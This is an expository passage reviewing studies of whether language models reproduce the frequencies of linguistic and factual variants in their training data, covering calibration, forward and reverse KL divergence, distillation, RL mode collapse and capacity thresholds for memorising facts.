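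This stability counts against strong conformity, even though the three types started equal. Conformity has no effect on exactly equal shares, but it magnifies any lead that arises by chance. Under the three-demonstrator formula of Denton and colleagues with D = 1, a type one percentage point above a third would pass 90% within 15 generations. The evidence is limited, since the breakdown by type comes from a single chain, and a language in which each marker was missing 10% of the time became unintelligible before any pattern of copying could emerge. Lian and colleagues contrast their networks with people, who often over-match in difficult tasks, which can make a language more regular over many generations.

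### Irregular verbs at 10%, 50% and 90%

Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, tested a much wider range of input shares. They studied Spanish verbs such as *salir* ("to leave"), which has the stem *salg-* in *salgo* ("I leave") and throughout the present subjunctive, but *sal-* in the other present-tense forms. About 7% of Spanish verbs follow this pattern. They compared networks whose training sets contained 10%, 50% or 90% such verbs, with 12 networks in each condition. For each invented verb, a network received two forms and had to produce a third. When the two forms had different stems, it had to choose which stem to use.

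The preference measure, the logarithm of the ratio of regular to irregular choices, averaged −0.08, −0.09 and −0.29 in the three conditions. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to irregular shares of about 52%, 52% and 57%. Matching the training frequencies would give 10%, 50% and 90%. The small increase disappears when the averages are taken over verbs instead of networks, which gives −0.05, −0.03 and −0.02. Spanish speakers who took the same test averaged 0.62, or roughly 35% irregular choices.

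The nearly flat response does not by itself show a failure of proportional copying, because the training shares of 10%, 50% and 90% irregular verbs are the wrong targets. The prompt already contained two different stems, and regular verbs do not alternate in this way. A learner that made full use of the prompt would have chosen the irregular stem almost every time, whatever the share of irregular verbs in training. The networks produced that stem in only 43% to 49% of their answers. Their main difficulty was extending the pattern to verbs with unfamiliar sound changes, so the experiment is better evidence about generalisation than about copying.

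This experiment also differs from plain maximum likelihood in two technical choices. Training used label smoothing, which takes a tenth of the target probability away from the observed token and spreads it over the vocabulary. The outputs came from beam search, which looks for the most probable complete form. The results therefore show which form was selected, but not whether its probability was 51% or 99%.

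### Problems with one right and one wrong solution

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests frequency matching against an exact benchmark. The main corpus has 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, a program put a random error into each wrong solution. In another, which has what Krestnikov calls coherent errors, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

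To score a model, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error program could have written for a problem, added up their probabilities, and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)].

A model that matches the corpus scores exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions are on the list.

The usual method compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, which gives the correct solution an unfair advantage. Suppose there are 12 possible errors, about the average for the random version. A model that has not memorised which error appeared might assign a probability of 50% to the correct solution and about 4.2% to each wrong one. The correct solution is then rated 12 times as probable as the wrong one in every comparison, even though the model has divided its probability evenly between right and wrong, as the corpus does.

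The table compares the methods on problems from the training corpus, averaged over four runs at each size. All values are percentages.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: share against all errors | Random errors: share against the one in the corpus | Random errors: comparisons won | Coherent errors: share | Coherent errors: share at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
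| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution has a 9-point advantage over random errors when all the errors are counted. The advantage appears three times as large if the correct solution is compared only with the error in the corpus, and four times as large if it is measured by the comparisons the correct solution wins. In a separate experiment that isolates the cause of this difference, Krestnikov replaced one false rule per problem type with two. The correct solution then won 79% of comparisons, up from 47%, while its share of the probability barely changed (47.9% and 47.8%).

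Coherent errors give results close to proportional copying. Much of the shortfall below 50% arises because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter than the correct ones, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave the correct solution between 49.3% and 50.7% on new problems. A test on Wikipedia text gave a similar result. Half of the paragraphs had a consistent set of substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France", and the models preferred the true version in 46% to 49% of comparisons. A simple comparison is fair here because each true paragraph had only one false counterpart.

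The smaller models' low values for random errors do not mean that these models favored errors. Krestnikov also trained models on a related corpus with no errors, where the correct solution should score 100%. It scored 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, because the smallest models spread probability over wrong solutions they had never seen. The result at 86 million is more reliable. A second corpus, made with a different generator, gave 59.4% at that size, and the larger models gave between 54.5% and 56.8% on new problems.

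### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

Krestnikov also trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with two or four random errors for each correct solution. These runs give three points on the transmission curve of the correct answer.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Proportional share of the correct solution | Measured share | Measured share at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
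| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The figure in the first row is lower than the 59.0% reported above because it covers a looser selection of problems. With only two runs at each ratio, the size of the advantage is uncertain, but all the points lie above the diagonal. Conformity cannot produce this pattern. If we treat all the errors as one variant, the correct solution is in the minority in the last two rows, and conformity would have lowered its share. If we treat each error as a separate variant, every solution to a problem is equally common, and conformity would have changed nothing.

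A curve that stays above the diagonal suggests a content bias, but not one towards truth itself, since most coherent errors kept their share. Krestnikov's explanation is predictability. A model can apply correct rules, or a consistent false rule, to many problems, but it has to memorise each random error separately. In a further experiment, a digit visible in the problem determined the wrong answer, so a model could learn which error to expect. The correct solution's share then fell to between 43% and 45% in the larger models, about 12 points below its share against random errors.

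Predictability does not explain everything. In that last experiment, the correct solution was still more probable than the error the digit determined, and the models may have become less confident in the correct solution. In another experiment, a single consistent false rule that changed only the first multiplication left the correct solution with 55.6%, even though the solutions were equally long. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

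The correct solution's advantage over random errors might also partly reflect poor fit. The score ignores any string that the error program could not have written. If a model fails to memorise an error and puts some probability on such strings instead, the correct solution's share rises even though its probability does not. Under either explanation, the models had not reached the lowest possible loss, where the correct solution would have exactly 50% in the evenly split corpus. They reproduced predictable variants nearly in proportion to their frequency in the corpus, but under-produced variants that they had to learn one at a time.

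In the same work, when coherent errors made up 60%, 70% and 80% of the solutions, the smallest model gave them the higher probability in 72%, 85% and 90% of comparisons. These figures show that the model followed frequency, but not whether it exaggerated the majority. They count how often the majority answer received the higher probability, and a perfectly proportional model would have scored 100% at all three levels. The figures could easily be mistaken for evidence of conformity because, plotted against the errors' shares, they look like the upper half of an S-shaped curve.

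### Word order in natural text

English speakers write "bread and butter" far more often than "butter and bread", although both are grammatical. Such pairs are useful for measuring copying because the two orders contain the same words. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025) asked in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences* whether language models rely only on how often each order occurs or also follow general tendencies, as people do, such as putting short words before long ones. In a model, such a tendency would be a content bias, since it would favour one order regardless of its frequency. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* that the 2025 study found the models' preferences came mainly from corpus patterns.

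Yang and colleagues measured how closely the strength of these preferences matches the frequencies in text. For 75 pairs of concepts in each of eight languages, they estimated the share of each order in large web corpora and compared it with the probabilities six models gave to the two orders. The models usually favoured the more common order, especially when one order was strongly conventional, but they were less accurate about how much more common it was. In Indonesian and Turkish, the models favoured the more common order for many pairs, but their preference was much stronger or weaker than the corpus shares. The match was closer in English.

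The measure of mismatch was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average. For English it ranged from 0.053 to 0.106 across the six models. If the calculation uses natural logarithms, 0.053 is about the divergence between a 70/30 split and a 94/6 split, so even a comparatively close match can leave substantial errors in individual pairs. The models matched Chinese frequencies most closely, but many Chinese pairs occur almost entirely in one order, so any learner that picks the majority order will come close.

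These results cannot settle whether the models exaggerate majorities. The divergence does not indicate the direction of a mismatch, so a model that turns 70% into 94% and one that turns it into about 41% receive similar scores. The web corpora were also not the models' own training text. The prompts may have added bias too, since Yang and colleagues pooled four kinds, one of which asked for the more common way of saying the expression. A proportional learner could reasonably give the majority order a higher probability after that prompt than in ordinary text. A cleaner comparison would use only neutral contexts and count the orders in the model's own training corpus.

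A model may store some information about the right proportion even when its output doesn't match it. Yang and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the internal activity of Qwen3-4B to estimate how lopsided each pair is in the corpus. On pairs held out of the predictor's training, its estimates had a rank correlation of up to 0.58 with the corpus values. Pushing the model's activity along the direction the predictor found weakened the model's preferences, which suggests that the information affects the output.

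### American and British English

Another test is the share of American English in a model's output. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 matching American and British forms and counted them in six corpora. The spelling pairs were 73% American in Wikipedia, 75% to 77% in four web-based or mixed corpora, and 87% in BookCorpus. The vocabulary pairs were less skewed, at 61% to 75% American.

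To measure model output, Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten models to answer questions in about 50 words. They excluded questions that contained any of the matched forms, then labelled each answer American or British according to how often its phrases occur in American and British books. When British English was not requested, 66% to 79% of the answers were labelled American. This range is close to the spelling shares in the corpora, but the two measures are not directly comparable because each answer gets a single label even if its phrases give mixed evidence.

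The same labelling method gave American English a 72% to 80% share in the six corpora, which is a fairer basis for comparison. By this measure, the models did not generally exaggerate the American majority. The comparison is approximate because the six corpora stand in for training text that most developers have not published. The questions may also have attracted a different mix of writers from the corpora as a whole. When the prompt asked for British English, the American share fell to between 30% and 70%, so the context strongly affected some models and barely affected others.

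The output figures for the ten models do not separate base models from post-trained ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they cannot isolate the effect of pretraining. Nayeem and Rafiei did separate the two in a test of prediction. They measured the loss of a base model and its post-trained version in each of five model families, using pairs of sentences that had the same number of tokens and differed only in a regional form. In every family, both versions had a higher loss on the British sentences, and the gap was larger after post-training.

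Proportional learning alone could produce the gap in a base model. If American forms are three times as common as British ones, a proportional learner should make the American sentence three times as probable, which gives the British sentence an extra loss of ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. The increase in the gap after post-training suggests conformity more strongly, but its cause is also uncertain. Nayeem and Rafiei also examined 21 post-training datasets, where American forms made up 76% of the matched forms overall and 84% in the chat data. A model could become more American by copying such data in proportion, without exaggerating the majority. Separating the two causes would require post-training the same base model on datasets with different proportions of American forms.

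### Calibration of answers

Calibration tests compare a model's probabilities with how often its answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues studied open-ended questions, where a model can give the same answer in different words. They sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if, for example, the largest group is correct on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

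More than 650 evaluations covered models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family, a base model and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimisation. This method teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones and does not reward accurate probabilities.

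The explanation is the earlier "easy win" argument, applied to the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Scaling the probability of its top answer down to 60% would reduce its loss by about 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, chosen separately for each level of confidence, can reduce its loss.

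A model can make such an adjustment only if it has some estimate of its confidence before it begins to answer. It writes one token at a time, so it has to change the first word to lower the chance of a "Paris" answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment is simple to compute when the model can predict, at each step, how likely it is to end up with its top answer. They argue, without a full proof, that the model will then learn the adjustment during pretraining.

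The results for step-by-step reasoning support this account. Base models were calibrated when they answered mathematics problems immediately, but underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning first. A model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The researchers also gave five Qwen2.5 base models a small amount of extra training to predict the distribution of their own answers from the question alone. The models that predicted this distribution most accurately tended to be the best calibrated.

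Good calibration in base models makes a general tendency to exaggerate majorities unlikely. A model with D = 1 would turn a true probability of 79% into 89%, so its confidence on such questions would exceed its accuracy by nearly ten points. But calibration is averaged over questions, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% on two questions, and the right probabilities are 90% and 50%. These also average 70%, so the model counts as well calibrated. Yet it is wrong by 20 points on each question, and looks anticonformist on the first and strongly conformist on the second. Its loss is about 0.10 nats per question higher than necessary.

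This kind of calibration also concerns only the top answer. If the corpus divides the remaining 30% equally between two other answers, a model could assign all of it to one and none to the other without changing its measured calibration. Rare variants can therefore disappear from the output of a well-calibrated model, and models do tend to underestimate the probability of rare sentences.

The test also uses an answer key, while proportional copying concerns what people wrote. If 70% of the relevant passages gave the correct answer to every question on a quiz and 30% gave the same popular mistake, a proportional learner would be only 70% confident in top answers that were always right, so it would appear badly underconfident. A learner that always gave the majority answer would be perfectly calibrated. The two standards agree only when the correct answers in the test occur at the same rates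 as the corresponding continuations in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues make a similar assumption, that each set of test questions resembles a reasonably large part of the training data.

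## How the objective treats variants the model cannot fit exactly

When a model cannot match the corpus proportions exactly, the loss function determines which errors in its probabilities are penalized least. Minimizing cross-entropy, which also minimizes the forward KL divergence, can lead to very different errors from minimizing the reverse KL divergence, which developers use in some later stages of training.

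### Two measures of mismatch

Let p_i be the share of string i in the corpus and q_i the probability the model gives it. The two divergences are

forward: D(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

reverse: D(q‖p) = Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i).

The forward divergence weights each log ratio by the corpus share, so it is large when the model assigns low probability to something common in the corpus. The reverse divergence weights each ratio by the model's own probability, so it is large when the model often produces something rare in the corpus. The table shows both, in nats, for a corpus that is 60% A and 40% B. In the last two rows, the model moves a tenth of the probability from A and B to a third string, C.

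| Error in the model | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| B gets 0.1% | 2.09 | 0.50 |
| B gets one in a million | 4.85 | 0.51 |
| C gets 10%, but is one in a million in the corpus | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| C gets 10%, but never occurs in the corpus | 0.11 | Infinite |

As B disappears from the model's output, the forward divergence grows without limit, while the reverse divergence levels off at 0.51. Textbooks therefore call the forward divergence mode-covering and the reverse divergence mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) traces both descriptions to Tom Minka's 2005 work and adds that a mode-covering model with limited capacity may spread its probability too widely.

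Some of that spread is useful. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can write valid new sentences only because it assigns probability to strings outside its corpus. The forward divergence penalizes such strings only slightly, whether they are valid sentences or nonsense.

### A model that chooses each letter separately

Suppose 60% of the strings in a corpus are "AA" and 40% are "BB". A restricted model must choose each letter independently, writing A with probability a in the first position and b in the second. Its cross-entropy is

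−0.6(ln a + ln b) − 0.4[ln(1−a) + ln(1−b)].

The terms in a and b are separate copies of the same 60/40 problem, so the loss is lowest at a = b = 0.6. The model then produces AA 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), BB 16% (0.4 × 0.4), and the mixed strings AB and BA 24% each. It reproduces the proportion of each letter exactly, but 48% of its output is strings that nobody wrote. The forward divergence is at its minimum, 0.67 nats.

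Any probability on AB or BA makes the reverse divergence infinite. The model can avoid both only by always writing A or always writing B. Always writing AA gives a divergence of ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats, and always writing BB gives ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats. The model therefore minimizes the divergence by writing AA every time, which is complete conformity.

This result still holds when mixed strings are rare rather than absent. If they make up 1% of the corpus, and AA and BB split the rest 60:40, the model with the lowest reverse divergence produces AA 98.2% of the time, a mixed string 1.8% of the time, and BB less than 0.01% of the time.

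The next table varies the share of AA in the original corpus, which has no mixed strings. All values are percentages.

| AA in corpus | Forward: AA | Forward: BB | Forward: mixed | Forward: AA among unmixed strings | Reverse: AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 64 | 32 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 40 | 16 | 36 | 48 | 30.8 | 0 |
| 60 | 36 | 16 | 48 | 69.2 | 100 |
| 80 | 64 | 4 | 32 | 94.1 | 100 |

The transmission curve for AA under the forward divergence is p², which lies below the diagonal everywhere between 0 and 1, and the curve for BB has the same shape. A conformist or anticonformist curve would cross the diagonal at one half. Both real variants lose probability to blends, so mode-covering error is neither conformist nor proportional.

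However, the minority loses a larger fraction of its share. When AA makes up 60% of the data and BB 40%, AA keeps three-fifths of its share and BB only two-fifths. A researcher who discarded the mixed strings as noise would find that 69.2% of the remaining output was AA, exactly what the flexible conformity rule gives with an exponent of 2. The exponent equals the number of letters. With ten letters instead of two, only 0.6% of the output would match a real variant, and 98% of that would be the majority variant. Anyone measuring a model's transmission curve should therefore report how much output matched no known variant, since discarding that output can make a mode-covering learner look conformist.

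The reverse divergence does not always favour the majority variant either. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, considers a target made of separate components and a model that can cover only one of them. The reverse divergence is the model's misfit to that component plus −ln of the component's share. If the model could imitate either variant perfectly, the more common one would give the lower divergence. In the 60/40 case, the minority variant gives the lower divergence if the model's misfit to the majority variant is more than 0.41 nats larger, which is the difference between −ln 0.4 (0.92) and −ln 0.6 (0.51). That would be a content bias towards variants that are easier to imitate.

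### Where real models face such restrictions

In an ordinary transformer, the second letter can depend on the first. The model can therefore write A with probability 0.6 and then repeat whichever letter it wrote, which reproduces the corpus exactly.

This restriction applies in practice to diffusion language models, which fill in several masked tokens at once to save time. They predict each position separately, then combine the predictions. *ParallelBench* (2025) gives the example of "New York" and "Mexico City" turning into "New City". *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) divides the forward divergence of such a step into two parts. The first is the error in each position's own probabilities, which training can remove. The second measures how strongly the tokens depend on one another, and improving the separate predictions cannot reduce it. In the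 AA/BB example, the whole 0.67 nats comes from this dependence.

A blend can even become the most probable output. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a corpus with "Harry Potter" in 40% of cases, "Star Wars" in 35% and "Clone Wars" in 25%. "Harry" is the most common first word, at 40%, and "Wars" is the most common second word, at 60%. Choosing each word independently therefore produces "Harry Wars" 24% of the time, more often than it produces any real title.

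Transformers have a similar problem when the relevant text is too far back for them to read. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) tested this with an artificial language whose distant parts depend on one another. Transformers with short contexts wrote text that was less coherent overall than the true language, and it closely matched the predictions for the best possible model that sees only the last few tokens. With a small working memory in the form of written reasoning, the transformers produced text that matched the true language.

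The AA/BB example is an extreme case of a general problem. Whenever a model misses a connection between two parts of a text, training with cross-entropy leads it to match the overall rates of the variants in each part but to combine variants that do not belong together. A model that loses track of whether a passage is British or American may still use "colour" and "truck" at the right overall rates but put them in the same paragraph too often.

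### A language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to tell which sentences' probabilities a model underestimates. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by creating a language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained GPT-2-medium on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output as the language to learn. They then trained new models on a million sentences sampled from that output and tested them on 500,000 others. For each test sentence, they compared the log probability under the new model with that under the original.

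The new models underestimated most of the test sentences, especially the rare ones. Some underestimation was inevitable. Averaged over sentences drawn from the language, the model's log probability minus the true log probability is exactly the negative of the forward KL divergence, so it is negative for any imperfect model, including a conformist one. It is more informative that the models did not overestimate the most common sentences, because a model that exaggerated whatever was already common would have.

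LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens in each test sentence, up to 30 times. The model gave too much probability to the heavily altered sentences and to random strings of tokens. As in the AA/BB example, the real strings had lost probability to strings that hardly ever occur in the language.

However, the cause must be partly different, because one of the new models had the same architecture as the model that defined the language. Some setting of its parameters would therefore have reproduced the language exactly, so its errors came from limited data and imperfect training.

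Long sentences are usually rare, and small errors at each token add up over a long sentence. LeBrun and colleagues checked whether this explained the greater underestimation of rare sentences. They multiplied the average error per token by sentence length and found that the actual errors on long sentences were larger than this estimate. The distortion was also worse when the artificial language was more predictable, as one would expect if models tend to spread probability too evenly.

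These results concern whole sentences, not competing variants within them. If a model halves the probability of a sentence in both its "color" and "colour" versions, the ratio between the two spellings stays the same. The experiment therefore shows that real sentences lose probability to noise, but not whether a minority spelling loses more than the majority spelling in the same sentence.

### Training sentences and unseen sentences

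The models stopped underestimating the probabilities of sentences they had trained on. Around the fifth pass through the data, GPT-2-medium gave both common and rare training sentences almost exactly their true probabilities. It still underestimated unseen sentences, and the gap between common and rare ones hardly changed.

The training sentences and the unseen sentences were random samples from the same language, so they differed systematically only in whether the model had seen them. Each pass through the data directly raises the probability of the training sentences, while an unseen sentence becomes more probable only if it shares words and patterns with them. Almost any long sentence is new, so the unseen set is the better guide to what the model will do with a new prompt. An experimenter who measured copying on training passages could find nearly perfect proportions that do not hold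 for other text.

More data reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. When LeBrun and colleagues trained models on 30 million sentences, using half a million new ones in each of 60 rounds, the errors fell at first and then levelled off. Current models train on trillions of tokens, far more than 30 million sentences contain, so the experiment cannot show where the errors would level off at that scale.

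### Evidence from larger models

Later studies of larger models lack true sentence probabilities, but they support the same conclusion. Zucchet and Linderman showed in tests on OLMo 2 and Pythia that a model's average entropy matches its loss. They infer that models that fail to fit the corpus exactly are more uncertain on average rather than overconfident. The AA/BB model is also more uncertain, with an entropy of 1.35 nats against the corpus's 0.67.

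Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models assign probability to text outside the range of real text. The entropy measurements alone cannot establish this, because a model that flattened a 70/30 split between two real variants into 60/40 would also have excess entropy while producing only real variants.

Token sequences that never occur in training provide more direct evidence that models leak probability. A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, always divides a given text in the same way, so if "the" is normally one token, the model never sees it in training as "t" followed by "he". *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GPT-2 and Llama models still give such sequences some probability. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, however small.

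Vieira and colleagues prove that removing the impossible sequences and rescaling the rest improves the fit by −log₂ Z bits, where Z is the chance that a whole generated string contains none of them. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the gain was about 1.4 bits per string, which implies that Z is roughly 38% and that about six in ten complete strings would contain at least one impossible sequence. However, the model gives these sequences very little probability at each token, and the gain is less than 1% of the loss on newspaper text. Larger models did not consistently give them less probability. The gains were about 1.5, 0.8 and 1.4 bits for the Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

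Most readers would never notice this leak, because it takes probability away from the usual encoding of a word without necessarily changing the word: "t" plus "he" still spells "the". Visible errors matter more once a model has to continue its own text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* measured how far entropy rises above the loss on human text in four families of base models, with up to 72 billion parameters. On Wikipedia passages and stories, the gap was nearly as large in larger models as in smaller ones. The average trend implies that a tenfold increase in size would reduce the gap by only about 11% on these texts, but would halve it on computer code.

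The explanation offered there starts from rare words. A model has to give them some probability, but when it produces one, the resulting context is poorly covered by its training data, so it may make further errors. Human text has so many rare words and ideas that more data keeps adding new ones that appear only once. If the frequency of the item at rank r falls as 1/r^α, the chance of producing such an item shrinks with the amount of data m as m^(1/α − 1). For text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero. For code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −0.33. The measured trends fit this account fairly well, but with only three datasets the connection is tentative. Developers usually suppress the leaked probability by sampling less from the unlikely end of the distribution, which also affects minority variants.

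### Reverse KL in distillation

Ordinary pretraining cannot minimise the reverse divergence, because the formula requires the true probability of any text the model produces, and a corpus supplies only examples. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, so the developer can use either the forward or the reverse divergence.

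Many researchers have preferred the reverse KL divergence for distillation, expecting a small student to do better by imitating the teacher's most likely outputs than by trying to cover them all. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) dispute the usual reasoning in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*. That reasoning is usually illustrated by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks, where the curve must either settle on one peak or stretch across them all. A language model's next-token distribution can have any number of peaks. Wu and colleagues prove that if the student can adjust every token's score freely, the forward and reverse divergences have the same single optimum, where the student matches the teacher exactly. If the teacher splits 60/40 between A and B in a single choice, the reverse divergence therefore also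 leads the student to 60/40.

The two can still take very different routes to that optimum. For a token with teacher probability p_j and student probability q_j, the forward gradient with respect to its score is q_j − p_j, just as in pretraining. Wu and colleagues give the reverse gradient as

q_j [ln(q_j / p_j) − D(q‖p)].

The factor q_j makes the reverse gradient small for any variant to which the student assigns very little probability. If the teacher assigns B 40% and the student assigns it 1%, the forward gradient is −0.39 and the reverse gradient is −0.04. If the student assigns it only 0.1%, the forward gradient is about 60 times as large as the reverse one. A student trained on the reverse objective may therefore still neglect the minority variant if training stops early, even though the final optimum does not require this.

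*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports that even when a model could represent the target fully, the reverse divergence moved probability onto only some of the right categories within a few training steps. This is compatible with the proof of Wu and colleagues, because their small examples needed about 200 passes to reach the shared optimum, and they note that developers typically stop after 10 or 20. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) also objects that small student models often lack the capacity the proof assumes.

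Zucchet and Linderman distilled larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. The forward divergence raised the student's entropy and the reverse divergence lowered it. This held for all three teachers, whether the student trained on its own answers or the teacher's, though each result comes from a single training run. The reverse divergence does not always concentrate probability. In a much simpler artificial model, it also raised entropy above the teacher's once the task became hard enough. A fall in entropy also does not show which variants gained probability, and these experiments did not measure whether the teacher's majority variants did.

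### Reverse KL in reinforcement learning

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, they often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, called the reference. The model's outputs often become less varied after this training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that these methods minimise a reverse divergence and therefore concentrate on one solution.

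GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the cause mainly in the distribution the model is aiming for. With the standard penalty, training minimises the reverse divergence from a target in which each answer's probability is proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If AA and BB start at 60% and 40% and earn equal rewards, the exponential factor is the same for both and the target remains 60/40. A model that reaches this target has copied the reference proportionally, despite using the reverse divergence.

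When β is low, small differences in reward have a large effect on the target. If BB earns 0.01 more than AA, its target share is 64% at β = 0.01 but more than 99.99% at β = 0.001, the β that GX-Chen and colleagues use to illustrate weak regularisation. The minority variant dominates because of its higher reward, so this is content bias, not conformity. If rewards are equal and the reference already gives one good answer nearly all the probability, the target keeps that imbalance, even at a lower β.

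A model that cannot match its target may still collapse in the way the AA/BB example suggests. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks in which every answer is either valid or invalid. The ideal target keeps all the valid answers in their original proportions, and matching it requires the model to coordinate its probabilities wherever those answers diverge. Learning to repeat one valid answer is much easier, so when the penalty is weak, training is likely to drift towards a single answer. This prediction is qualitative and does not imply that the surviving answer was originally the most common.

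## Limited capacity and the loss of rare material

A model can match the proportions in its corpus only for material it has stored, and every model has limited capacity. Training uses that capacity for whatever lowers the loss most, so frequent material takes priority over material that appears only a few times. A small model may therefore learn nearly all of the common material and almost none of the rare, which can look like a bias towards majorities.

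### Capacity as a budget

Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2024 that models store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, a result that *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also reports that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. At two bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters can hold about 140 million bits, or 17.5 megabytes.

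Suppose the answer to a question such as "Where was this person born?" carries H bits of information, and a fraction f of all the model's predictions require it. Storing the answer uses H bits of capacity and lowers the average loss by fH bits. Each bit of capacity therefore lowers the average loss by f bits, which depends only on how often the fact comes up.

The same capacity could instead improve the model's predictions of ordinary text. The loss on such text falls with capacity M roughly as C + kM^(−α), where C, k and α are constants, so one more bit lowers it by about

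kαM^(−(α+1)).

A learner that makes the best use of its capacity stores a fact only if the fact's frequency per prediction, f, is greater than the amount by which one more bit of capacity for ordinary text would lower the loss per prediction. If that amount is a millionth of a bit, the learner stores a fact that comes up twice in a million predictions but not one that comes up once in two million.

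In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compare this to the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag of limited size. They prove that if many facts are equally frequent, the best learner stores none of them until its capacity reaches a threshold, and stores all of them once its capacity exceeds that threshold by the total information they contain.

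### A threshold for learning biographies

Gu and colleagues tested this with biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed the biographies with web text, varying the wording and sentence order each time a biography appeared, and trained models from scratch on 32 billion tokens. To test a fact, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether greedy decoding produced exactly the right answer.

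| Parameters | Biographies | Biographies' share of the training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 320,000 | 10% to 25% | Near zero |
| 70 million | 320,000 | Above 30% | Rises steadily |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 10% to 30% | Near zero |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 40% | About 80% |

The two models' thresholds are not directly comparable, because the larger model had four times as many biographies to learn. The larger model's threshold was lower per biography, with each one making up roughly a third as much of the text as at the smaller model's threshold.

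With biographies at 20% of the text, accuracy stayed near zero even after longer training. Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and the larger one four times as long, until each had appeared about 200 times. When the biographies' share was above 40%, the training time the smaller model needed to reach a fixed accuracy was inversely proportional to the share. Below 40%, the time grew much faster as the share fell. At 25%, it was more than double the prediction of an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares.

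A model can learn more facts when developers remove some from its training data. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% or less of the training text. When the researchers kept a random quarter of the biographies, each one appeared four times as often for the same share of the text. Accuracy on the full set rose to 23.5%, so the model had learned nearly everything it was shown. Keeping 56.25% of the biographies raised accuracy to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% brought it back to near zero. How often each fact appears therefore matters, not just the total amount of biographical text.

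The jump is sharp partly because every biography appeared equally often, so they all crossed the threshold at about the same point. Real facts differ in frequency and difficulty. Gu and colleagues note that the jump may be less apparent in such mixed material, although individual facts can still have thresholds.

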